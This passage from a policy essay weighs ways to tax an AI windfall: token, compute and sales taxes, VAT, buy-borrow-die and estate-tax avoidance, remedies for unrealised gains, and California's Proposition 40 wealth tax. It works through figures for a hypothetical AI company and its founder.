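A tax on sales of AI services to American customers would apply wherever the model runs. But a company with the best model does not have to sell access to it. It could instead use the model to design drugs, trade shares or write software, and the tax would not cover what it earned that way. If the example company replaced $1.6 trillion of its AI sales with sales of other products, a 5% tax on AI services would raise $120 billion, or 60% of the target, and narrowly survive. If it replaced $2.4 trillion, the tax would raise $80 billion and fail.

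Casar's rule on affiliates would help if the drug business were a separate company that bought tokens from its parent. If both were part of a single company, there would be no purchase to tax. Faivre and Cen point out that a percentage tax does not work on computing that a company uses itself, because that computing has no price, and suggest a fixed charge per unit instead. Wyden's estimated minimum would also address this, but it covers only the cost of the computing.

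Bundling has much the same effect for consumer products. A phone maker could buy tokens wholesale and sell a $1,000 phone with an assistant included. If the tax applies only to AI services that consumers buy, it collects nothing, and if it applies to the whole phone, it is mostly a tax on phones. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies according to how they advertise, since many want customers to think of their products as AI. But a 5% tax on a $1,000 phone is $50, which might be enough to persuade a phone maker to stop advertising the phone as AI.

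Developers also choose how their models split text into tokens. If a developer redesigned its system to use 750 tokens instead of 1,000 for the same answer, a fixed tax per token would collect 25% less. The developer could also stop selling by the token and charge by the finished task or by the month. Casar's alternative calculation, based on revenue, removes most of the benefit of doing so.

A tax on sales of AI services could also miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because there may be no sale to tax. Casar's bill would tax a company that runs one if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, but this would be hard to prove against a company that grew without hiring anyone. The lost revenue matters less for a windfall plan, however, because customers who switch to a free model stop paying the companies that were earning the windfall.

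As AI becomes more efficient, a tax on physical inputs raises less money for the same output. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a developer who finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half as much computation. A tax on computation then raises half as much, while a fixed charge per token raises as much as before. An electricity tax has the same problem, unless lower costs lead people to use so much more AI that total power use keeps rising.

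### Taxing final use first

In a Brookings paper, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood explain when each of these taxes makes sense. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

In the first stage, taxes on wages stop raising enough revenue. The most a government can collect from them, as a share of output, is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people change how much they work when their after-tax pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital gets 40% of income, and under 10% when capital gets 90%.

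Korinek and Lockwood would replace wage taxes mainly with taxes on consumption. A 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, because each dollar then buys only 80 cents' worth of goods. This is true whether people spend the dollar today or in ten years, so the tax gives them no reason to save less.

A token tax fits this plan if it applies only to final consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses because of a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a tax makes a bakery avoid AI that would have cut its costs, the economy produces less and there is less to share. A government can usually raise the same money by taxing the bread instead. By the same reasoning, taxes on chips and data centres are a first-stage fallback for governments that cannot tax consumption enough.

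Exempting sales to businesses greatly reduces revenue. If final consumers account for 30% of the example company's sales, a 5% tax on sales to consumers raises $60 billion, compared with $200 billion from a 5% tax on all sales. Raising $280 billion, or 20% of the company's book profit, would require a 7% tax on all its sales or a 23% tax on sales to consumers.

In the second stage, a tax on consumption misses most of what AI produces, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare the tax to a yearly harvest from a growing tree, where a larger harvest gives people more now but slows the tree's growth. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption next year, and is about 4% of the capital a year. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, and AI capital earns 20% a year, the best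 rate is about 11%. A 4% tax on the example company's $3 trillion of invested capital would be $120 billion a year.

It may be hard to tell when the second stage has begun. Korinek and Lockwood say it could begin just because a few people own the AI industry and already consume all they want. The example company's founder is close to that point. Her shares gained $0.5 trillion in the year. If she buys $1 billion of goods, a 25% consumption tax collects $250 million, or 0.05% of her gain. The rest might be taxed if she or her heirs ever spend it, but that would be too late to support people who are losing their jobs now.

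In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a government should instead start taxing AI when people in office and other thinking jobs begin to consider switching to manual work. This could happen well before AI uses much output for itself, while wages still matter.

### Collecting a token tax at the point of sale

Irwin and colleagues accept Korinek and Lockwood's first stage and work out how a token tax might operate in it. The government would add a percentage to what the AI provider bills. Business customers would not pay, and only providers above a certain revenue would have to collect the tax. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Greece would receive the tax on a user there even if the model ran in Texas. Countries with neither AI companies nor data centres could therefore still raise revenue.

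They expect some providers to cheat by underreporting tokens, by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or by hiding the tokens that a model produces while it reasons. Their answer is to use cloud companies as tax inspectors, in three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the provider's reported tokens with its own records of what ran on its machines.
2. If it cannot verify the count, the provider pays a standard amount for that type of model, based on average use. The idea resembles the official price in Norway's oil tax.
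3. If that also fails, the provider has to open its systems to outside auditors.

Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledge, so for now a government would have to rely on the third. Another difficulty is that no cloud company monitors companies that run models on their own hardware. For these companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and built-in ways of checking what the chips are doing.

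Much of this system would be unnecessary if the tax were a percentage of what customers pay, because an auditor could check invoices and bank records, as with any sales tax. Token counts would be needed only for a fixed charge per token, or for in-house use that produces no invoice. Cloud companies are also not always independent inspectors. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google would be inspecting its own models as well. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that both provides cloud computing and develops models, but that company would be auditing itself.

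Faivre and Cen are less committed to any one design. They note that a tax on tokens misses the computing used to train models and may encourage companies to build AI in-house, although they doubt that a low tax would persuade an ordinary business to take on that expense. An electricity or water tax covers both training and in-house use, but data-centre operators pay it, and it affects AI companies only through higher prices. Faivre and Cen therefore suggest that a government might combine several taxes. They also warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the revenue are scattered and unorganised.

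### Cost and competitiveness

Critics first object that taxes on receipts ignore costs. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, warns that Wyden's plan could push tax rates on data centres above 100%. For example, if an operator makes $3 of profit on every $100 of receipts, a 3% tax on receipts takes all of its profit, and a 4% tax takes a third more than its profit. Data centres that rent out computing power in a crowded market could easily have margins that thin, while the companies with the windfall would lose only a small share of their profits.

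Taxes on sales between businesses also add up at each stage of production. Suppose a data centre charges a model developer $40, the developer charges a software company $70, and the software company sells its product for $100. A 3% tax on each sale comes to $6.30. If one company does all three jobs, it makes only the $100 sale and pays $3. Germany taxed every sale this way until 1968, when it switched to value-added tax, partly because the old tax favoured large companies that did everything themselves. An AI tax with the same fault would give that advantage to the large AI companies it was meant to tax.

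How a sales tax is split between customers and owners depends on how far the price is above cost. Suppose it costs the example company 50 cents to provide an extra dollar's worth of service. A 5% tax leaves it 95 cents of each dollar, so it sets its price as if the cost had risen to 52.6 cents. A company with no close rivals would typically pass on about half of that increase and raise its price by around 1.3%, so its owners would bear most of the tax. If competition had already pushed the price down to cost, the price would have to rise by 5.3% and customers would pay the whole tax. Customers therefore bear a larger share of a sales tax when the windfall is smaller.

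The competitiveness argument against these taxes is that AI companies would invest less or leave. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, expected a proposal to withdraw Virginia's data-centre tax break to "effectively halt investment". Virginia kept the break, so the prediction remains untested there. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative people and companies do move to places with lower taxes, and propose phasing in a token tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels. They also argue that the risk of mass unemployment outweighs somewhat higher prices, in response to the objection that cheaper AI would spread its benefits widely if governments left it alone.

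Some people in the industry are open to such taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models and called it a "reasonable solution", although it would cost his own company money. Bill Gates supports a tax on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would pay 10% on the tokens it uses.

Gordon and Patel complain that people are debating which tax to adopt before settling what the tax is for. For example, the sponsors of Casar's bill want it to save jobs by making automation more expensive and also to pay for new jobs, but the more it discourages automation, the less money it raises.

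### Lessons from taxes on digital sales

Several governments tax large technology companies' revenue from local users, usually from online advertising, marketplaces and social media. France introduced a digital services tax of 3% in 2019 and Britain one of 2% in 2020, both limited to very large groups. These taxes held up well against avoidance. Britain's National Audit Office found that the British tax raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than forecast, and that five companies paid about 90% of it. Rapid growth in online business during the pandemic explains some of the excess. But because the tax was on revenue, companies also couldn't reduce it by adjusting transfer prices or deducting losses.

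Customers seem to have paid a large part of the digital services taxes in France and Britain. Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 3% in France and 2% in Britain, and Google added a 2% charge to British advertisers' bills. A 2019 study by the French tax firm Taj predicted that the large internet companies would bear only 5% of the French tax, and that consumers and businesses using their platforms would bear the rest. But Taj prepared the study for a technology lobby group, which had an interest in that answer. Google's surcharge is also weak evidence, because Google sells advertisements by auction and advertisers can bid less to offset the charge.

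Trade retaliation did more damage to digital services taxes than avoidance did. In 2020 the US government announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, and the next year it announced similar tariffs against six other countries. It suspended both sets while governments negotiated over Pillar One, the plan to tax some corporate profit where customers are. Canada went ahead with a 3% tax that covered revenue back to 2022, and its budget watchdog expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. In October 2024 Google began adding a 2.5% charge to Canadian advertisers' bills because of the tax. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later, the day before the first payment was due.

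A token tax would provoke the United States at least as much as a digital services tax, because most of the largest AI companies outside China are American. But American pressure does not always succeed. Britain kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt token taxes in groups, since the EU has kept its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

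Value-added tax on imported digital services has caused much less conflict. It applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, and businesses can reclaim what they pay, so it falls on final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Until 2015, a company selling e-books or downloads from one EU country to consumers in another charged its own country's VAT, and Amazon and Apple both sold from Luxembourg, which had low rates. Since then, the customer's country has set the rate, and sellers can report all their EU sales through a single website. Governments collected about €3 billion this way in the first year. The system already covers AI subscriptions, and foreign sellers must register even if they have no office in the EU.

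VAT also solves the bundling problem. A French shopper pays 20% on a phone whether or not it includes an assistant, and on a drug whether a chemist or a model designed it, unless the drug qualifies for a lower rate. The United States has no VAT, and many states do not tax software subscriptions. A 5% US VAT on the example company's sales to consumers would raise the same $60 billion if all those consumers were American, and the company could not reduce the sum by selling other things instead of AI. But people would also pay the tax on everything else they buy, even if they had lost their jobs, so the government would have to give much of the money back to them.

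## Reaching gains that owners never sell: deferral, borrowing and inheritance

Companies and their customers pay the taxes on profit, computing power and AI sales. The owners' gains are separate from the company's profit and, in a boom, larger. In the year that the example company made $1.4 trillion of book profit, its shareholders became $5 trillion richer, and $500 billion of that belonged to the founder. She owes nothing on that gain while she keeps the shares. If she sold enough shares to make a $500 billion gain, she would owe $119 billion, because the top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8%. Leiserson and Yagan (2021) point out in *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate* that this rate is well below the top rate of 40.8% on other income.

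### Buy, borrow, die

Edward McCaffery, a law professor, coined this name for a way to live off gains without ever paying income tax on them. The founder would take three steps:

1. Buy. She got her shares when the company was worth almost nothing, so nearly all of their $2 trillion value is gain.
2. Borrow. She wants to spend $1 billion a year. To get it by selling, she would have to sell $1.31 billion of shares and pay $312 million in tax. Instead she borrows the $1 billion from a bank, with shares as security, and owes no tax on the loan. Each year she borrows another $1 billion plus the interest. At 5%, she owes about $66 billion after 30 years, or 3% of her holding even if the share price never rises again.
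3. Die. Because of the step-up, her heirs can sell $66 billion of shares, report no gain and repay the bank. The $476 billion of income tax that a sale of the whole holding would have brought in is gone for good.

The first two steps both avoid a sale, which tax lawyers call a "realization" event, as Heath (2024) explains in *Taxing “Borrow” in “Buy/Borrow/Die”*.

Owners save tax by waiting to sell, and save more by holding their shares until death. Suppose $100 of shares grows by 7% a year for 30 years. An owner who paid 23.8% tax on each year's gain would end up with $475. If she instead paid once, on selling at the end, she would have $604, the same as if she had paid about 12% a year, so waiting alone halves her effective rate. If she died without selling, her heirs would have $761 and the rate would be zero.

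### What the estate tax catches

The federal estate tax takes 40% of whatever a person leaves above $15 million. On $2 trillion that would be about $800 billion, more than the income tax that the step-up cancels, but in practice the families of the very rich pay far less.

*How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched *Forbes* magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns for 2010 to 2020. When unmarried people on the list died, estate tax came to 6.8% of their wealth as estimated by *Forbes*. The rate was this low because the estates' reported value was 39% of the *Forbes* estimate, deductions (mainly gifts to charity) left 45% of that taxable, and the tax took 39% of the taxable part. Married people's estates paid only 0.8%, because whatever goes to a surviving spouse is exempt until the spouse dies. At the unmarried rate, the founder's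 estate would owe $136 billion.

*Forbes* may overstate some fortunes, but Balkir and colleagues think the low reported values probably reflect techniques rich families use to undervalue assets. The founder cannot easily undervalue shares that trade every day, so she would try to move them out of her estate before their price rises.

A common tool is the grantor retained annuity trust. She puts $100 billion of shares into a trust that must pay her back the same amount plus interest at an official rate, say 5%. Her children get whatever is left. If the shares rise by a third in a year, the trust returns $105 billion and the children keep $28 billion. Gift tax has the same 40% rate as the estate tax, but the taxable value of her gift is almost zero because the trust was due to pay back everything she put in, with interest. If the shares fall, the trust has cost her only the lawyers' fees. In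 practice, these trusts usually last at least two years, and she can set up a new one each year.

Shares she gives away during her life do not get the step-up, so the children take over her very low purchase price. But many trusts let the founder swap assets, so late in life she can borrow cash, exchange it for the trust's shares and die owning them. The shares then get the step-up, while the cash is already outside her estate.

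She can also give shares to a foundation that she and her family run. If she leaves it $500 billion, her estate deducts the whole gift and saves $200 billion in estate tax. If she gives the shares while she is alive, the foundation pays a 1.39% tax when it sells them, or about $7 billion instead of $119 billion. The money leaves the family, and the foundation has to spend about 5% of its assets a year on charitable purposes. But she can choose those purposes and the trustees, and the foundation can vote the shares. US law generally caps the combined stake of a foundation and its insiders at 20% of a company's votes, and her 10% is below that limit. The people designing a windfall plan would have to decide whether a gift like this counts as sharing the gains. Balkir and colleagues found that the 400 richest gave 11% of their income to charity each year, about as much as they paid in income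 and payroll tax.

#### Tax-free early shares

Some gains escape tax even when the owner sells. US law exempts part of the gain on shares bought directly from a company that had at most $75 million of assets at the time. Once the owner has held the shares for five years, the exempt amount is $15 million or ten times what she paid, whichever is higher. The founder, who paid almost nothing, gets the $15 million exemption, which saves her $3.6 million in tax. She can multiply that saving by giving shares to relatives and trusts that each claim their own $15 million exemption. An early investor who paid $50 million could take $500 million of gain tax-free.

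This capped exemption matters little for a windfall measured in trillions. *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes* (Fox and Liscow, 2024) cites a Treasury estimate that the exemption would cost $1.8 billion in 2024, though Congress made it more generous the next year. Retirement accounts have no such cap. *Written Testimony for Hearing, "Examining How the Tax Code Affects High-Income Individuals"* (Huang, 2023) describes founders who put undervalued shares into Roth accounts, which exempt later growth. The technology investor Peter Thiel built up $5 billion in one.

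### What the richest Americans pay

According to Balkir and colleagues, the 400 richest Americans paid 23.8% of their income in tax in 2018–20, compared with an average of 30.2% for the whole population and about 45% for people with the highest salaries. The 23.8% figure matches the top tax rate on gains only by coincidence. The figures include all taxes and count tax paid by a company as tax on its owners. Income here means "economic income", which is mainly the owners' share of company profits, whether or not the company pays them out. It leaves out most of the rise in share prices.

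Other measures of income give very different rates for the same people. The next table also includes the founder, assuming she takes no salary or dividends, so her only tax is a tenth of the company's $168 billion bill, or $16.8 billion.

| Tax counted | As a share of | 400 richest | Example founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes, 2018–20 | Income on personal tax returns | 57.1% | No income reported |
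| All taxes, 2018–20 | Economic income | 23.8% | 12.0% |
| All taxes, 2010–19 | Rise in wealth plus taxes paid | 21.2% | 3.3% |
| All taxes, 2018–20 | Wealth | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Federal personal income tax, 2010–18 | Rise in wealth plus taxes paid | 8.2% | 0% |

The last row comes from Leiserson and Yagan, who were economists in the Biden White House. They did not have matched tax returns, so they started from published figures for the 400 taxpayers with the highest reported incomes, who are often not the 400 richest. Warren Buffett reported $11.6 million of income in 2015, which did not put him among the top 14,000 taxpayers. Leiserson and Yagan therefore scaled the tax down by 37%, and other reasonable assumptions gave them rates between 6% and 12%. A later version, *What is the average federal individual income tax rate* (Yagan, 2023), covers 1992 to 2020 and puts the rate at just under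 10%.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained confidential tax records for the 25 richest Americans, who paid $13.6 billion in federal income tax from 2014 to 2018. This was 3.4% of the $401 billion rise in their wealth, a figure ProPublica calls their "true tax rate" (*How We Calculated the True Tax Rates of the Wealthiest*). It was 15.8% of the $86 billion of income they reported (*You May Be Paying a Higher Tax Rate Than a Billionaire*).

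The economist David Splinter thinks the 23.8% estimate is far too low and puts the rate at 38%. According to the Cato Institute, he makes three main changes. Removing some gains that he believes the researchers counted twice adds 3 points, dividing family fortunes among all the relatives who share them adds 8, and including state and local taxes that he thinks the data missed adds another 3. These are serious objections to the average, but none would raise the founder's rate, because she owns her shares alone, has sold none and has no income for a state to tax.

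Her rate falls from 12% of economic income to 3.3% of her rise in wealth because the share price has risen faster than profits. This also happened in the 2010s. Balkir and colleagues estimate that reinvested profits explain only 14% of the rise in the price of the listed companies that the 400 richest owned. The gap between share prices and profits could be wider in an AI boom, so the historical averages probably overstate the tax rate that the owners of a windfall would pay.

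### Holding costs more tax than borrowing

Borrowing accounts for little of the lost tax, though it gets most of the attention. If the founder pays for everything she buys with loans, she avoids the $312 million in tax she would have owed if she had sold shares instead. She avoids $119 billion, about 380 times as much, by not selling the shares behind the year's gain.

Fox and Liscow found the same pattern in the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, which deliberately includes many rich families. In 2022 the richest 1% took on new debt equal to about 2% of their economic income, which Fox and Liscow define as taxable income plus new unrealised gains. New unrealised gains made up about 40% of that income. The group owed $1 trillion in total and held $23 trillion of unrealised gains. If they had sold assets instead of taking out new loans, their average tax rate would have risen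 by only 0.2 percentage points.

Most rich people borrow little, Fox and Liscow argue, because they have more taxable income than they spend. They live on salaries, dividends and business profits, invest what is left and keep the shares, a strategy Fox and Liscow call "buy, save, die". About 54% of the richest 1% have almost no debt, though 15% owe more than 5% of their wealth. The survey behind these figures leaves out the 400 richest families, who might behave differently. From company filings and rough calculations, Fox and Liscow estimate that these families owe about $100 billion and take out new loans each year worth less than 2% of their economic income.

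Loans matter more when an owner uses them for large purchases. If the founder borrowed $100 billion to take over another company instead of selling shares, she would avoid $31 billion of tax.

### Testing the remedies

The next table shows how much the founder would pay under each remedy. The tax at death covers her whole $2 trillion holding, and the other remedies cover this year's $500 billion gain.

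| Remedy | Tax | When she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Treating loans as sales | $0.24 billion | When she borrows $1 billion |
| Taxing gains at death | $476 billion | At death |
| Taxing gains yearly | $119 billion | The same year |
| Interest charge on late payment | $316 billion | On a sale 20 years later, with 5% interest |
| 25% minimum tax | $125 billion | Over the next few years |

#### Treating loans as sales

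*No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires* (Liscow and Fox, 2024) proposes taxing billionaires who borrow against their assets as if they had sold some of them. For example, Liscow said in a Tax Notes interview that someone who borrows $10 billion against assets that cost $1 billion would pay tax on $9 billion. Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Dan Goldman released a similar proposal in 2026.

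Taxing owners when they borrow against their gains would stop them from spending those gains untaxed. The tax would be due when the owner has cash to pay it, and nobody would need to appraise her whole fortune. But the law would have to cover loans from her own company, since Elon Musk once borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX, as well as loans to trusts and holding companies. It would also have to add the amount already taxed to the purchase price used to calculate her gain when she sells, or she would be taxed twice.

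The main objection to taxing borrowing against unrealised gains is that it would leave nearly all of those gains untaxed. Equitable Growth's *Closing the billionaire borrowing loophole would strengthen the progressivity* puts the revenue at over $100 billion in ten years, and the unrealised gains of households worth more than $100 million at $8.5 trillion. An owner who lives on her dividends instead of borrowing would pay nothing extra.

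#### Taxing gains at death

Congress could treat death as a sale, as Canada has since 1972, or make heirs take over the original purchase price. Either change would end the permanent escape from tax, but treating death as a sale is stronger, because heirs who take over the old price can delay the tax for another generation by not selling. Huang cites an official estimate that the step-up costs about $60 billion a year, roughly six times what the loan tax would raise, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. She also notes that unrealised gains make up more than half the value of the largest estates.

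An owner could still delay the tax for decades. If the founder is 40, it might not be paid for fifty years, long after AI has taken people's jobs, and her family would have all that time to lobby for repeal. Congress ended the step-up in 1976 and restored it in 1980, before the change had taken general effect. The law would also need to cover gifts, as well as trusts that can hold assets for generations without a death triggering the tax. The Biden administration proposed taxing such trusts as if they sold their assets every 90 years. Opponents mostly object that heirs would have to sell farms and family businesses to pay the tax, but exempting a few million dollars per person would protect most of those heirs and cost a windfall plan very little.

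#### Taxing gains yearly

Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would tax gains on traded shares every year, so owners could neither delay the tax nor escape it at death, and the government would collect the money during the boom. The founder would also owe $357 billion on her $1.5 trillion gain from earlier years, and could spread that payment over five years.

Critics say she may not have the cash. To pay $119 billion she would have to sell 6% of her shares, which would cut her stake in the company from 10% to 9.4%. Those shares are only 0.6% of the company, so selling them over a year need not push the price down much. Losing control is a more realistic worry, since a founder who paid this way every year would gradually lose her votes.

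Falling prices cause a bigger problem. If the company's value dropped back to $15 trillion the next year, the founder would have paid tax on a gain she no longer had. Under a fair law, the government would refund the $119 billion, but it would owe such refunds just after a crash, when its other tax revenue was also collapsing. Without refunds, owners would be taxed on gains that later disappeared.

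Part of the gain also comes from investors' expectations of future profits, and the company will pay tax on those profits when it earns them. Supporters answer that this is also true when an owner sells shares, and the law already taxes that gain.

Owners could avoid the yearly tax by keeping their companies off the stock market. Balkir and colleagues found that private businesses made up 58% of the wealth of the 400 richest. Economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Unrealized gains taxes are a pointless hassle*, thinks taxing unsold gains is unnecessary because Congress can simply raise income tax on people with high incomes. Lawyers dispute whether the Constitution allows a tax on a gain before a sale.

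#### An interest charge on late payment

Wamhoff and colleagues explain that Wyden's bill would let owners of hard-to-appraise assets wait until they sell, then pay a higher tax that removes the benefit of waiting. If the founder held the year's gain for 20 years before selling, she would owe the $119 billion plus $197 billion of interest. Nobody would have to value the asset in the meantime, and she would have cash from the sale to pay the tax.

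The government would still have to wait for its money, and an owner who expected a friendlier Congress could hold on and hope for repeal. The charge also depends on when the gain arose. Without yearly values, the law has to assume a pattern, such as steady growth from purchase to sale. An owner whose asset gained most of its value just before she sold would then pay too much, and one whose gain came early would pay too little.

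In 1991 the economist Alan Auerbach published a design that avoids this guesswork. It ignores the purchase price and takes a share of the sale price that depends only on the tax rate, the interest rate on safe investments and the years of ownership. With a 23.8% tax rate, 4% interest and 20 years, the share is about 17%. On $2 trillion of shares the founder would owe $347 billion, compared with $476 billion under the present tax on a sale, which charges no interest. The formula gives owners no reason to delay a sale, but it taxes only the return on a safe investment, so it leaves out the windfall.

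#### A minimum tax on the very rich

The Biden administration's 2025 budget proposed that households worth more than $100 million pay income tax of at least 25% of their income, counting unrealised gains as income. Anyone whose ordinary tax fell short would pay the difference and subtract it from the tax on a later sale. The founder, with no other income, would owe $125 billion, which she could pay in instalments.

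The tax would reach owners however they held their wealth, because it covers private companies and property as well as traded shares. That breadth is also its main weakness, since officials would need a yearly value for everything a rich household owns. The proposal would have let people with few traded assets postpone payment in return for an extra charge, so some deferral would remain. Critics call unrealised gains "paper" gains. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replied, in a paper that Portside republished, that by this reasoning Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are not rich until they sell their shares.

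#### Raising the rates

In *The Rich’s Real Tax Trick Isn’t ‘Buy, Borrow, Die’*, Fox and Liscow now favour a simpler approach of raising rates on salaries, dividends and realised gains and reforming the step-up. They estimate that the income tax already covers about 60% of the economic income of the richest 1%, so a few extra percentage points would raise hundreds of billions of dollars without new valuation rules.

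This works better for the richest 1% than for the few people who would own most of an AI windfall. If Congress raised the rate on gains from 23.8% to 40.8%, the founder's tax on a $500 billion sale would rise to $204 billion, but she would still owe nothing if she did not sell, and the higher rate would give her more reason not to. Congress has faced this problem for a century. It first gave gains a lower rate in 1921, when it cut the top rate from 58% to 12.5% on property held for more than two years, according to Tax Notes (2025). It did so partly because high rates were discouraging sales.

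Fox and Liscow's proposal would reach the founder's gains only if Congress also taxed gains at death, and then only when she died. A plan to raise money while people are losing their jobs would have to use the yearly tax or the minimum tax.

### How much it could do for the federal budget

The forecasts that Gordon and Patel cited come from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper starts from the official projection that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later, then adds faster growth from AI and varies who gets the extra income.

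| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | None | n/a | 175 |
| Gains for everyone | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |
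| Permanent job losses, gains taxed like the richest fifth's other income | 1 point | Owners and workers in the richest fifth | 81 |

In the scenario with permanent job losses, AI adds one percentage point of growth a year, twice as much as in the two scenarios where the richest fifth get the gains. Debt still ends at 126% of GDP in all three, because in the job-loss scenario all the extra income goes to owners, who pay less tax on it than workers would. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15% of it. Half of the income comes from new investments that only just cover their costs, which current law taxes at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and exceptional profits, which they estimate is taxed at 28%, with 21% corporate tax and then 9% on what is left for shareholders. The average is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion.

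The last row instead uses 25.9%, the average rate that the richest fifth pay in all federal taxes, which lowers debt by a further 45 points of GDP. Gordon and Patel call this taxing the gains at ordinary rates, but 25.9% is well below the top rate on wages. The 9% rate for shareholders is only about a third of 25.9%, because Dynan and colleagues allow for gains that owners postpone or never pay tax on. If shareholders paid the full 25.9% as their gains arose, the overall rate would be about 20% by the same arithmetic, roughly halfway from 15% to 25.9%. Raising the overall rate to 25.9% would mostly require heavier taxes on companies' new investment.

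These forecasts probably make the budget look healthier than it would be. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from benefits and other programmes growing more slowly than the economy. Congress has usually not let this happen to spending outside the largest benefit programmes. The last row also leaves out how investors would respond. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that some capital would move abroad unless governments acted together.

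Gordon and Patel conclude that Congress should concentrate on taxing income from capital properly, because that would do more for displaced workers and the budget than any special tax on AI. They warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had solved the problem. A broad tax on capital income also wouldn't require anyone to decide which companies sell AI, as the token tax would. If a drug company grew rich by using its own model, its owners would pay tax on their gains like everyone else.

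But a tax on shareholders' gains reaches only some shareholders. Pension funds and charities are largely exempt, and foreigners usually owe no US tax when they sell American shares. In 2020 Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that taxable accounts held only about a quarter of US corporate stock. If that were true of the example company, a yearly tax at 23.8% would cover $1.25 trillion of the $5 trillion gain and raise just under $300 billion. The corporate tax is the main way to collect anything on the other three-quarters of the shares. Wamhoff and colleagues want to strengthen it because they expect technical and legal trouble for any tax on unrealised gains, and the corporate tax would still collect part of the money if that tax failed.

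## Taxing large fortunes directly: valuation and moving away

A wealth tax takes a percentage of everything a person owns, minus debts, whether or not they have sold anything. The founder of the example company could not postpone the tax by keeping her shares. At 2% a year, she would owe $40 billion on her $2 trillion, and a similar sum the next year. A tax on her yearly gain would raise more during the boom but nothing in a flat year.

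An annual wealth tax initially takes a smaller share of an exceptional gain than of an ordinary one. If her shares rise by 7%, a 2% tax takes more than a quarter of the gain. In the example year they rise by a third, and the same tax takes 8% of the gain. However, the tax continues to apply to the windfall in later years for as long as she stays rich.

Because there is no sale, the government has to value her shares, she has to find the cash to pay the tax, and there has to be a rule for deciding where she lives. In November 2026 Californians voted on a tax whose drafters tried to solve all three problems.

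### How Proposition 40 would have worked

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the whole net worth of Californians with more than $1.1 billion. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, so someone with $1.02 billion would have paid 1%. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the tax covered assets worldwide except most pensions and directly owned real estate. Health care would have received 90% of the revenue.

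The tax applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so moving away after that date would not have avoided it. The tax was based on the value of their assets on December 31 of that year. Giving assets away would have done little to reduce it, because most large gifts made after October 15, 2025, the day the measure's backers filed it, still counted toward the giver's taxable wealth.

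Taxpayers could pay over five years, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. A founder with $2 trillion would have owed $100 billion, plus $15 billion in charges if she had spread the payments over five years. Someone whose listed shares were worth less than her tax bill could sign a contract to defer the rest, and pay 5% of whatever she took out of her private company at any later date. The contract would still have applied if she left the state.

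The exemption for real estate left an obvious gap. If the founder borrowed $100 billion against her shares and bought office buildings in her own name, the debt would reduce her taxable net worth and the buildings would not count toward it, so her tax would fall by $5 billion. But the measure let tax officials disregard a transaction if avoiding the tax was a substantial purpose of it.

### Putting a value on shares

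Listed shares are easy to value because anyone can look up the closing price, and large shareholders and company insiders have to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. Private shares are harder to value because they have no daily price, and their owners usually know far more about them than the tax office does.

Norway taxes listed shares at their market price and unlisted ones at the company's book value, roughly what its accounts say its assets are worth after debts. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) cites an estimate that the book value of unlisted shares was about 70% of their market value in 2021. If the founder's shares were private and she reported them at 70% of their value, a 2% tax would raise $28 billion, or 70% of the $40 billion target, and would survive. If she reported them at 39% of their value, as the estates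 of the richest Americans did, it would raise $15.6 billion and fail.

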